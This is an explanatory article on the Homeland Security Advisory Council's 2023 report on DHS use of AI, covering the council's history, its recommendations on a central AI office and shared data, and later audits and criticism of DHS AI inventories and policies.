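# The Homeland Security Advisory Council's 2023 report on using AI in DHS missions

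## The council, its assignment and the September 2023 vote

In September 2023 the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC), an outside panel that advises the US Secretary of Homeland Security, approved a report on how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could use artificial intelligence in its own work. The council's AI Mission Focused Subcommittee had drafted it at the request of Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. The draft called for a central AI office and better use of the department's data, and the council added an amendment on keeping people involved in decisions. This account of the report relies on official notices and press coverage of the vote, not on the report's own text.

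The government formed DHS after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by joining twenty-two existing agencies, and by 2023 the department employed about 260,000 people. Its operating agencies, which DHS calls components, include Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In an April 2023 speech, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023), Mayorkas listed six missions: countering terrorism, securing the borders, running the immigration system, protecting computer networks and critical infrastructure, responding to disasters, and, new that year, fighting crimes of exploitation such as human trafficking. Advice on using AI "in DHS missions" therefore had to cover work as different as inspecting cargo and handling immigration cases.

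### What the council is

Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, the Secretary may create advisory committees and appoint their members. Such a committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing, for at most two more years at a time. The charter in force during the AI study ran from March 11, 2023 to March 11, 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's renewal notice, *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023).

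DHS press releases date the council's founding to March 19, 2002, but a notice in the Federal Register (2022), the government's official journal, gives April 2003. The two dates may mark different legal beginnings, because the first is earlier than the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, which contains the Secretary's power to appoint advisory committees.

The council's advice does not bind the Secretary. Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, limits advisory committees to advisory functions unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and leaves decisions on their recommendations solely to the President or a federal officer. An older version of the council's charter, the Department of Homeland Security's *HSAC Charter*, describes the council's duties as "solely advisory in nature". Mayorkas could adopt or shelve a report the council had approved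 without a second council vote.

Council members serve at the Secretary's discretion, although official notices call the council "organizationally independent". In March 2021 Mayorkas ended the terms of dozens of members to move to "a new model" for the panel, as CBS News reported in *DHS Secretary Mayorkas guts Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2021). Representative John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, objected that Mayorkas was dismantling a critical body of bipartisan experts, but conceded in the committee's *Katko on the Disbanding of the Existing Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2021) that members "serve at the pleasure of the Secretary".

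Rebuilding the council took a year. The television station KVIA reported that Mayorkas asked only two of the old members to stay: William Bratton, a former New York City police commissioner, and Karen Tandy, a former head of the Drug Enforcement Administration. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general who had served on the 9/11 Commission, joined as co-chair. Members came from business, government, policing and advocacy. The law firm WilmerHale's *Jamie Gorelick Appointed by DHS Secretary Mayorkas* (2022) lists among the appointees Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors; Cheryl Andrews-Maltais, the chairwoman of the Wampanoag Tribe of Gay Head Aquinnah; and Noah Bookbinder, who led the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. In December 2022 the department amended the charter to provide for two co-chairs,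 a vice chair and member terms of one to three years.

### The March 2023 assignment

On March 27, 2023, Mayorkas sent the council a memorandum asking it to set up six subcommittees. The Department of Homeland Security's official notice of the assignment, also titled *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), groups them under four subjects. One was the department's AI strategy, which Mayorkas divided between two subcommittees. The AI Mission Focused Subcommittee was to study how DHS could best use AI to advance critical missions, and the other how DHS should build defenses against an adversary's use of AI.

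The remaining four subcommittees had little to do with AI. One would review homeland security grants, including how DHS measures the risks that determine who receives money. Another would examine alternatives to detention, in which immigration authorities supervise people without holding them in custody. Two would look at the DHS workforce, one at its workplaces and the other at its skills. All six were to report in time for a public vote in mid-to-late summer, which gave the subcommittee on using AI in DHS missions less than six months to cover a department of a quarter of a million people.

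Mayorkas split the AI work in two, with one part handled in public and the other in closed proceedings. The AI Threats and Defense Subcommittee was to assess how adversaries could exploit AI and to recommend research and defenses against them. Its draft was marked "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive", and the Department of Homeland Security's *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023) announced a closed session on August 29 for the council to debate it and vote. According to the notice, the session was closed because disclosure could frustrate actions the department was proposing to take. The report on DHS's own use of AI went to an open meeting, so the public could follow the debate on how the department might use AI on travelers, immigrants and citizens.

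Mayorkas's April speech shows why he wanted the advice. He opened it by reading a chatbot's one-sentence answer to a question about how threats to the country had changed in twenty years, and said that about 100 million people a month were asking such systems questions. He said he was fascinated by AI's promise but worried about its capacity for error and its value to an adversary. He promised that the department's own use of AI would be "rigorously tested to avoid bias and disparate impact" and explainable to the people the department served. He had asked the council for findings to guide both the department's use of AI and its defense against it, but he said the pace of change meant that the department also had to act at once.

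### The AI Task Force

The immediate action was a separate body, the DHS Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which Mayorkas announced in the same speech. The council's subcommittee consisted of outside advisers with no operational role. The Task Force sat inside the department and had projects to run. Security Today's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* sets out the first four:

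- using AI in trade and supply chains, to screen cargo better and to identify imports that people had made under forced labor;
- countering fentanyl, by detecting shipments of the drug, tracing the chemicals used to make it and finding the key points in criminal networks;
- adding AI to digital forensic tools, to find and rescue children suffering sexual abuse online and to identify the perpetrators;
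- assessing, with partners in government, industry and academia, how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure.

The first three projects were applications of AI. The infrastructure project was a study, and it came closer to the questions Mayorkas had given the threats subcommittee. The Task Force had 60 days to produce a plan of operations and milestones for all four, well before the council was due to report. DHS had thus chosen its first AI priorities without waiting for its advisers, and the subcommittee would be making recommendations for a program already under way.

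The Task Force was also the main channel for the council's advice to the department. Its duties included "reviewing and where appropriate implementing" the council's findings on AI, so officials had to review the advice but could decline any part of it. The Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*, an entry in the nonprofit's guide to US agencies with a role in AI, omits "where appropriate" and describes the Task Force as responsible for reviewing and implementing the council's recommendations.

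The same entry dates the memorandum creating the Task Force to April 20, 2023. It lists the Science and Technology Directorate and the department's chief AI officer, who is responsible for AI policy across DHS, as the Task Force's joint leaders, and names Eric Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov as co-chairs. It also records a $5 million item in the department's 2025 budget request that mentions the Task Force. Part of the money was for planning computing infrastructure and preparing data for use in AI models, which is close to what the subcommittee had by then recommended on data.

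### The vote

The council took up the AI report at a public meeting scheduled for September 14, 2023, at the DHS campus at St. Elizabeths in Washington. The Department of Homeland Security's meeting notice, *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), listed briefings, public comment, deliberation and a vote on four draft reports. Federal law requires advisory committees to meet in public unless the President or the head of the agency finds legal grounds to close a session.

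The public had little opportunity to respond to the AI report. People could listen to the meeting by telephone and speak during a comment period. DHS would send the four drafts to registrants only after registration closed at 5 p.m. on September 13, which was also the deadline for written comments. Anyone who relied on DHS's copy to read the AI report could therefore comment on it at the meeting, but not in writing beforehand.

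The council approved three reports, on AI, the workforce and the grant program, according to *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program* (Bennet, 2023). The workforce report proposed changing training and combining office and remote work, and the grants report proposed a revised method for assessing threats. Los Angeles fire chief Kristin Crowley also joined the council at the meeting.

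The fourth draft on the agenda, on alternatives to detention, does not appear in Bennet's account of the vote or in a second trade-press article, the Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce, AI Process Improvements* (2023). The council may have postponed that report, rejected it or dealt with it in some other way, but there is no good basis for saying which.

The AI report passed with a change to the subcommittee's draft. According to the Potomac Officers Club article, the full council put forward an amendment maintaining human involvement in AI decision-making, at the last stage before the report went to the Secretary. The article does not quote the amendment, and Bennet does not mention it. Both writers drew on the department's announcement of the meeting, so their agreement on the main points is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would be. Neither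 gives a vote count or says whether anyone dissented.

It is also unclear who wrote the report. The notices and press accounts consulted do not name the subcommittee's co-chairs or members. Gorelick co-chaired the council as a whole, and Hysen and Kusnezov led the Task Force, a separate body. The council's roster does not identify the subcommittee's members either, because Mayorkas had divided that year's work among six subcommittees and a council member could have served on any of them.

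### A new council

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees, including the council that had approved the report sixteen months earlier. His memorandum cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

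Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, protested in a letter nine days later (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). He accepted that every President has a right to choose advisers but called it shortsighted to dismiss them with no replacements ready. He urged the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or appoint qualified successors quickly. His letter included a table of the committees and the legal authority for each. Congress had required many of them by statute, but the HSAC rested on the agency's own authority, so no law required Noem to keep it.

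She kept the council. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Committee Charter Renewal Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025) extended the charter from March 5, 2025 to March 5, 2027, cut the membership from 40 to 35, fixed terms at three years and replaced the co-chairs with a chair and a vice chair. A week later DHS announced that it would abolish several other advisory bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board and the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee, which both covered subjects close to that of the 2023 report.

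Trump chose South Carolina governor Henry McMaster as chair in April 2025, according to *Gov. McMaster to Chair First Meeting of Homeland Security Advisory Council* (South Carolina Governor's Office, 2025). The other members followed in June. Edwards (2025) counts 22 appointees in *DHS Unveils New Homeland Security Advisory Council Members*, with Florida state senator Joseph Gruters as vice chair. Others included former New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani, broadcaster Mark Levin and Bikers for Trump founder Chris Cox. Andreessen, whom Mayorkas had appointed in 2022, was also on the new list.

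The charter notice still described the council as nonpartisan and independent, but the department's June announcement called it an "America First HSAC" of experts committed to fulfilling the President's agenda (HSToday, *President Trump Announces Appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council*, 2025). Two appointees were serving officials close to the people they would advise: Corey Lewandowski, chief adviser to the Secretary, and Nicholas Luna, an assistant to the President. Partisan turnover was not new. The Washington Times (2025) called the council a "political football", citing the dismissals under both Biden and Trump.

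At the new council's first meeting, on July 2, 2025, Noem wanted advice on "how to fire people who don't like us", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Kristi Noem Looks to Fire Homeland Workers ‘Who Don’t Like Us’* (2025). Markwayne Mullin replaced her as Secretary in March 2026, according to News Radio 94.3 WSC's *Senate Confirms Markwayne Mullin As Secretary Of Homeland Security* (2026).

Mullin added three members that September. Newsroom America's *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2026) names them as Mark Blair, a training commander in a Florida sheriff's office; Lindsey de la Torre, who runs a national security company; and Louis Gregory, an entertainment producer who previously held senior law enforcement posts. The announcement does not name the council's current chair. Neither it nor the June 2025 announcement mentions the 2023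 AI report. In 2023 the council's agenda had included updates on what the department had done with earlier recommendations, but the members who voted for the AI report lost that way of following up on it when Huffman ended their terms.

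## What the subcommittee advised and the case for it

The subcommittee wanted DHS to set up a central AI office and make more use of the data it already held. Bennet describes an office "that can enforce policy" and draw on the department's data systems and data lakes to make operations more efficient. A data lake is a shared store of large amounts of data from many systems, kept in their original form. The Potomac Officers Club described the office's role more mildly, as promoting the use of AI inside the department. Neither account quotes the recommendation, so it is unclear how much power the subcommittee wanted the office to have.

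Neither account mentions advice from the AI subcommittee on procurement, staffing or computing infrastructure. The recommendations on telework and training came from the council's workforce subcommittee, which also urged DHS to spend more on adopting new technology, as MeriTalk reported. Neither account gives the AI subcommittee's reasons, so the case for each proposal has to be reconstructed, mainly from what DHS was doing at the time and from officials' testimony to Congress on the day of the vote.

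### The promised benefits and the department's existing uses

A summary passage from DHS's *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report* (2023), quoted in a library catalog, lists four benefits of AI: better transportation security, faster processing of migrants, stronger supply chains and the interception of contraband. All four depended on DHS using AI in an "ethical, informed, and responsible manner". The passage does not quantify them. It also refers to an AI strategy that DHS published in December 2020, so the subcommittee was adding to an existing plan.

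DHS had plans for AI in all four areas and was already using it in some of them. Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, described the work to a House subcommittee on September 14, 2023, in a hearing that opened about an hour before the council was due to meet. The table uses the department's own descriptions of its programs, taken from Hysen's written testimony, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023). It adds cybersecurity, which the quoted passage does not mention. In a press release the same day, DHS (2023) also listed supply chain security and critical infrastructure protection among its current uses of AI, but gave no examples.

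| Area | In use, according to Hysen | Planned or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation security | Optional face matching for some air travelers in Detroit and Atlanta; photo matching for mobile driver's licenses from seven states | Automatic threat detection in baggage scanners |
| Migrant processing | No current use described | Decision support for officers working through the backlog of immigration applications |
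| Supply chains | No current use described | Identifying goods made with forced labor |
| Contraband | Models that flag vehicles at border crossings; more than 200 surveillance towers on the southwest border | A first review of cargo and vehicle scans |
| Cybersecurity | No current use described | Finding and fixing software vulnerabilities in federal networks and critical infrastructure |

Hysen's most detailed example came from the San Ysidro crossing in San Diego, where more than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter the country each day and an officer has less than a minute to assess each one. A Customs and Border Protection (CBP) model took under 1.4 seconds to find a suspicious pattern in one car's crossing history and send an alert. The officer referred the car for a closer search, which turned up more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. Hysen credited referrals from such models with 240 seizures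 so far that year. He did not say how many flagged cars had nothing illegal in them, so we can't tell how often the alerts were right. Officers might also have made some of the 240 seizures through ordinary inspections.

### The case for a central office

By September 2023 DHS had disclosed 41 uses of AI, and Hysen said every agency and office in the department was working to adopt it. Without a central office, several components could buy similar face-matching or image-analysis software and test it to different standards. A central office could set one standard and share the results. The argument for letting it enforce policy is that components under pressure to shorten lines or seize more drugs have a reason to judge their own tools leniently, and an office that could only advise would depend on their cooperation.

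Gaps in the public list of AI uses offer some support for this. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, cited a Stanford white paper that had found important uses missing from agencies' lists and gave a DHS facial recognition program as an example (transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). An office that could require every component to report all its AI uses would be better placed to close such gaps.

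The Defense Department already had a central office of this kind. Its head, Craig Martell, told the same hearing that the office worked on data quality, performance measures and shared development tools for the whole department. It was also creating checks to find errors and imbalances in data before anyone built a model. Few DHS components could easily build all of that alone.

Martell also gave a reason to limit such an office. He said AI was not a single technology, and that each use needed its own data, algorithms and measures of success. Officials at headquarters know less about a truck lane in Laredo than the officers who work there, and a slow approval process could hold back a tool that works. The proposal is most convincing if components design and run their own systems while the central office sets the tests and can refuse a system that fails them. Even then, the two press accounts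 together describe an office that would both promote AI and police it. If DHS judged the office by how much AI the components adopted, its staff would have a reason to avoid refusing systems.

### The case for shared data

A model can find patterns only in the records it has access to. The San Ysidro alert depended on a history of earlier crossings, which the officer at the booth would have had little time to study. Combining records from several systems could extend this method, for example by letting a model analyze an importer's past violations together with a scan of its latest shipment. Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, already ran a system that searched for criminal patterns in large collections of data, including material taken from mobile phones under court order.

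Shared storage also saves work, since once one component has cleaned and labeled a set of images, another can use them. Because a data lake keeps records in their original form, analysts can use them later to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the department collected the data.

That flexibility is also the main objection to the idea. A person who gives information to apply for an immigration benefit may not expect an enforcement agency to search it years later. Arati Prabhakar, the President's science adviser, had warned in her written statement for the hearing that privacy could erode further as more sensitive information went into training AI systems. A wrong entry in a shared store can also mislead every component that relies on it. It is not clear from the press accounts which data the subcommittee wanted to pool, who would have access or how long DHS would keep the records.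 Those details largely determine whether the gain in efficiency would justify the intrusion.

### The amendment on human involvement

The full council's amendment was about keeping people involved in decisions made with AI. Martell gave the best technical argument for it at the hearing, although he was speaking about the Defense Department, not the amendment. He described modern AI as "statistics at scale", in which developers gather large amounts of data about the past, build a model from it and use the model to make predictions. Every such model will sometimes be wrong. If a system labels a school bus as a truck, a person watching can catch the error, and the correction can help improve the model.

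Hysen made a legal and political argument to a panel of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. He said that DHS used AI to support law enforcement officers' decisions, and that the officers remained responsible for those decisions. This means a traveler who objects to a search can hold a person to account.

Two members of Congress raised problems that a general commitment to human involvement does not solve. Clay Higgins, a former law enforcement officer, asked whether AI could dull officers' instincts, much as satellite navigation has left many people unable to read a map. An officer who sees hundreds of correct alerts may approve later ones without checking them. William Timmons asked how a person could take part when a system's whole value was its speed, as with a swarm of armed drones. Martell answered that repeated training would show users when they could trust a tool,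 and that whoever chose to deploy it would be responsible for the result.

Martell's answer broadens the idea considerably. Human involvement can mean that an officer approves each decision, a supervisor reviews a sample, or an official decided once to switch the system on. The Potomac Officers Club's one-sentence description of the amendment fits all three.

### A worked example: cargo screening

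Cargo screening shows how shared data, a model and an officer's judgment would work together. Five months before the council's vote, DHS's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023) set out for contractors what CBP wanted from the software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the inspection process in *Land Port Inspections* (2025). Suppose a truck arrives from Mexico with a manifest listing ceramic tile.

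Before a truck arrives at the border, CBP staff use its manifest, past inspections and intelligence reports to judge whether it needs extra attention. At the crossing, the truck drives through an X-ray portal, which scans the cab at low energy while the driver stays inside, then scans the trailer at varying energies. CBP stores these images in the cloud and gives them to contractors to train their models.

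The model then analyzes the new image. CBP asked for software that could find anomalies in uniform and mixed loads, detect alterations to a vehicle, and check the cargo against the tariff category on the manifest. A trailer full of tile, for example, should produce a dense, regular pattern, so a fainter patch in the middle would not match what the model had learned from earlier images of similar loads.

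The software would highlight the patch to alert an officer in a command center, and it could link the image to other CBP records. The officer looks at the image and sends a finding to a colleague at the inspection booth, who questions the driver and either releases the truck or refers it for a secondary inspection to find out whether the patch is a package of drugs or a badly stacked pallet. Officers there may bring in dogs, measure the density of the trailer's walls, unload the tile or drill into the vehicle.

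The case for automating part of this is the number of images to review. According to GAO, CBP was scanning about 32 percent of the commercial vehicles entering at the southwest border in February 2025, and Congress had told it to plan to scan all of them by 2027. Scanning them all would roughly triple the number of images. Hysen had warned that having staff review every scan would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring.

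With so much traffic, even a low error rate could also produce many false alarms. About 13 million commercial vehicles entered through land ports in fiscal year 2024. If CBP scanned them all and a model wrongly flagged one clean truck in a hundred, officers would face about 130,000 false alarms a year. That error rate is only an illustration, but genuine finds are rare by comparison. CBP, which had 15 truck portals in early 2025, said they contributed to 34 seizures between May 2024 and May 2025, although those seizures included more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs.

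CBP's long-term aim, as DHS described it, was a platform that would analyze images of low-risk trade and travel autonomously and help officers with the high-risk ones. An officer at the booth would still meet the driver of a low-risk truck and take part in the decision to admit it, but no person would have looked at the scan. If the software missed a hidden package, it would highlight nothing for the officer to question, and no one would correct the model. A strict reading of the council's amendment would require someone to review at least some of the scans the software had cleared, while a loose reading would require only the officer at the booth.

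The software took longer to arrive than the 2023 plans implied. A CBP pilot was due to run in 2023 and 2024, with about a million images available to developers, but in early 2025 the agency was still training the algorithms to move them out of testing, according to FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*. In April 2026 CBP asked companies for ideas again. It said scan data was growing faster than people could analyze it, and it wanted tools that would highlight areas of interest and assign risk scores while keeping a "human-in-the-loop", according to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*.

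### The policies DHS announced that week

On the day of the council's vote, DHS announced its first chief AI officer and two new policies on AI. The announcement overlapped with some of the subcommittee's advice but did not go as far as the rest.

Mayorkas gave the new post to Hysen, who stayed on as chief information officer. DHS described the job as promoting AI innovation and safety within the department and advising its leaders. This role is close to the Potomac Officers Club's version of the central office, but weaker than Bennet's because the description includes no enforcement power. DHS also did not mention a new office.

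Policy Statement 139-06 set rules for buying and using AI. It barred DHS components from building systems that gave inappropriate weight to characteristics such as race, religion or nationality, and from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. DHS also promised a framework for assessing the risks of every use at an early stage. HSToday reported that six senior officials, including those responsible for procurement, privacy and civil rights, would form a working group to recommend a lasting policy, with a formal directive due within twelve months. Components were to consult the group on reducing risks. DHS had thus begun to coordinate AI policy centrally, but mostly through consultation.

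The second policy, Directive 026-11, was firmer. It covered face recognition and face capture (detecting or extracting a face from an image). It required testing for bias, and the chief information officer and the head of the component concerned both had to approve each technology. In urgent cases a component could ask for a 30-day provisional approval. The approval requirement gave Hysen real power over components, but only as chief information officer and only for these face technologies. Perkins Coie's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition, Face Capture* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that the directive let US citizens opt out of some uses outside law enforcement and banned software that infers characteristics from a face, except for approved age estimation.

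The directive also prohibited enforcement action based on face recognition alone. This was the closest of the rules announced that week to the council's amendment, but it required officers to have evidence besides a face match, while the amendment concerned a person's role in the decision. Neither policy, as DHS summarized them, included the proposal to make more use of data lakes.

The council's vote cannot have caused these measures, because both predate it. Mayorkas had signed the policy statement in August, and Congress had required it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* dates the face recognition directive to September 11, three days before the vote, and records its removal from the department's site in February 2025. DHS credited both policies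 to the AI Task Force and mentioned the council's subcommittees only as a separate source of advice. Hysen co-led the Task Force and could have seen the subcommittee's ideas in draft, but neither DHS nor reporters covering the announcement said that he did.

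## Where auditors and civil liberties groups disagree with DHS

In September 2023, DHS announced AI rules that outsiders could hold the department to. Most of the audits and critiques published since then assess the department's AI program rather than the council's report. They relate to the subcommittee's advice only indirectly, by describing what happened in the areas it covered.

### Central control

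Seven weeks after Mayorkas assigned the AI study, Nancy Mace's subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2023) wrote to him about the new AI Task Force. The subcommittee wanted the Task Force to succeed but feared it would "further complicate the Administration's already fragmented approach towards AI governance". The letter's examples all came from outside DHS: a White House blueprint for an AI bill of rights, a telecommunications agency's plan for a report on AI, and a pending order on technology investment in China. Mace was worried about too many bodies making AI policy across the government, not about DHS components acting independently. A central office inside DHS would not have solved that problem, and she might have thought it added to it.

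The letter also criticized the memorandum creating the Task Force for never mentioning border security. Four months later, Hysen gave Mace's subcommittee a detailed account of AI at the border, including the San Ysidro seizure.

By the end of 2024, DHS had moved toward central control of its AI with a chief AI officer, the Task Force and several working groups. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, praised these steps in an audit but found that they had not produced a complete system of oversight. The audit made 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (January 30, 2025).

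The inspector general's main finding was that DHS had never drawn up a plan for carrying out the AI strategy it published in 2020, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*. The department therefore had no common way to align its components' programs or report their progress. It was also unclear when the DHS Privacy Office had to check that an AI system complied with privacy law and policy. The inspector general wanted components to adopt the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking their uses of AI. DHS agreed with all of the findings.

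The inspector general also urged the department's AI policy working group to develop a comprehensive framework for managing risk, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. DHS had promised a risk framework in September 2023, but apparently had not finished it sixteen months later. Its formal AI policy was also late. DHS had expected to issue a directive within twelve months, but it released Directive 139-08, which covers using and acquiring AI, in January 2025, the same month as the audit.

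DHS has conceded the findings, so only the remedy remains open. The audit supports the subcommittee's premise that the components needed more central direction. But DHS already had several central bodies, and none had made the components carry out the 2020 strategy. That favors an office able to enforce policy, like the one Bennet described, over one that would mainly promote AI.

### Knowing what is in use

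No office can control AI systems it does not know about, and the public has even less information. Its main source is the AI use case inventory, the list of non-classified AI uses that each federal agency must publish. DHS has kept one since 2022. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found 67 uses in the 2023 inventory and 158 active uses in the next one, and called the increase a significant achievement. Law enforcement was the most common purpose in the 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

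Early versions of DHS's AI inventory were unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported in February that one of the two cybersecurity uses of AI DHS had listed was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identified it as Automated Scoring and Feedback, a tool that models cybersecurity threats. DHS reviewed entries before publishing them but did not check whether the systems were AI.

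The other tool searched cybersecurity reports for personal information, to prevent unnecessary sharing. GAO checked how the tool was managed against eleven practices and found four fully in place, five partly in place and two missing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the component that ran the tool, had not documented the sources of the data used to develop it or assessed whether the data were reliable.

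DHS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them all as implemented. Under guidance from October 2024, a manager in each component is responsible for the accuracy of that component's entries, and a department-level official reviews them.

The inspector general raised a different problem, omissions from the public inventory. The audit found 66 AI uses that DHS had recorded internally but left off that inventory without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This is a secondhand account, and some of those uses may have qualified for an exemption that nobody documented.

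Later disputes have been more about what the inventory entries contain. Under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the inventories, a use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not. Most of these safeguards, and the duty to report on them, then no longer apply.

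In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) studied how entries changed across the government-wide inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. They argue that each year's inventory overwrites the last, much like a palimpsest, a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over.

Entries in the lists have no permanent identifiers, so the researchers first matched them by title, then scored the rest for similarity and checked the likely pairs by hand. This gave them 1,332 uses to follow from 2024 to 2025. They compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so that a change in the questions would not be mistaken for an agency withholding information. They also read two groups of entries closely: 171 deployed uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024,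 and all 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact in 2025 but decided were not.

In 2024, agencies across the government rated 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. By 2025, they had moved 44 of those uses out of the top category. They moved 28 of them directly to "not high-impact", a change that required no explanation, and didn't explain 18 of those 28 changes.

Some agencies performed worse than DHS. The Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs accounted for most of the answers given in only one of the two years. Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses, but most of those uses belonged to DHS or the Social Security Administration.

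The DHS entries were weaker on risks. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, DHS wrote that it would identify potential impacts in a later assessment. For a model that assesses passengers' security risk, DHS acknowledged false alarms, missed threats and possible bias against certain travelers, but did not say who would review a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, used a model called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to abscond while living in the community during an immigration case. In 2024 DHS listed false positives and bias as risks, and said that people had an established way to contest an outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives and said that the law barred an appeal. It also dropped country of origin from the list of personal characteristics the model used.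 DHS didn't explain these changes, so readers can't tell whether the model changed or only its description.

The study is limited because the researchers worked from what agencies published and did not observe any system in operation. Their matching could also have missed a use that an agency had renamed or split.

DHS revised its inventory again in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. OMB had told agencies to discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply by then. The revision filled in most of the missing safeguard information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), but critics asked what had happened with those systems between April and July.

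Some of the revisions removed information. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard details it had published. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt a system from the safeguards, and deleted the reader's safeguard entries, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. DHS handled other revisions better. It gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database and raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score and the résumé tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, credited DHS for revisiting the list but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven".

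In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO had found the required information in DHS's January inventory when it reviewed it in February, according to EconoTimes. That finding does not settle the dispute, because GAO was checking whether the information was present, while the critics wanted enough detail to judge a system's risks. GAO's review also came before the April deadline and the July deletions. Judging by the revised entries, DHS now tells the public much more about which systems it has than about how well they work.

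### Human review and surveillance

DHS has cited human involvement, the subject of the council's amendment, as a reason to classify some tools below high-impact. It argues that if an officer reviews a tool's output and makes the decision, the output is not the principal basis for that decision. In one entry that Das and colleagues examined, DHS wrote that a tool's results "can only be utilized for investigative leads". It took a similar position on ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that ICE officers can find people. According to EconoTimes, DHS said officers validate the leads before deciding what to do.

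Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defense a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Das and colleagues explain how software can shape an outcome even when a person makes the final decision. Before an officer sees any cases, a tool that ranks or flags them has already determined which ones get a close look. The officer has no reason to look at the people the tool passed over, just as with a cargo scan that the software has cleared.

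DHS's reading has support in OMB's definition, which depends on the words "principal basis". It would also be excessive to put every search tool through the same process as a system that decides cases on its own. But DHS's argument relies on officers rejecting bad results, and the inventories contain little evidence that they do. In 2024 OMB asked agencies whether a system that could affect rights or safety was able to act without direct human involvement. It dropped that question in 2025. The amendment may have been meant to add human involvement as a protection, but DHS treats that involvement as a reason to apply fewer of the other protections.

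A separate argument concerns surveillance under Directive 139-08. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that DHS revised the directive in September 2026 and quietly released it the next month. The new version still forbids improper uses of AI to watch or track people systematically or on a large scale, or to predict their emotions or behavior. DHS cut language about equity and underserved communities. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

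The most disputed change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Bowman told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expected that any capable chief AI officer could find a justification for a waiver.

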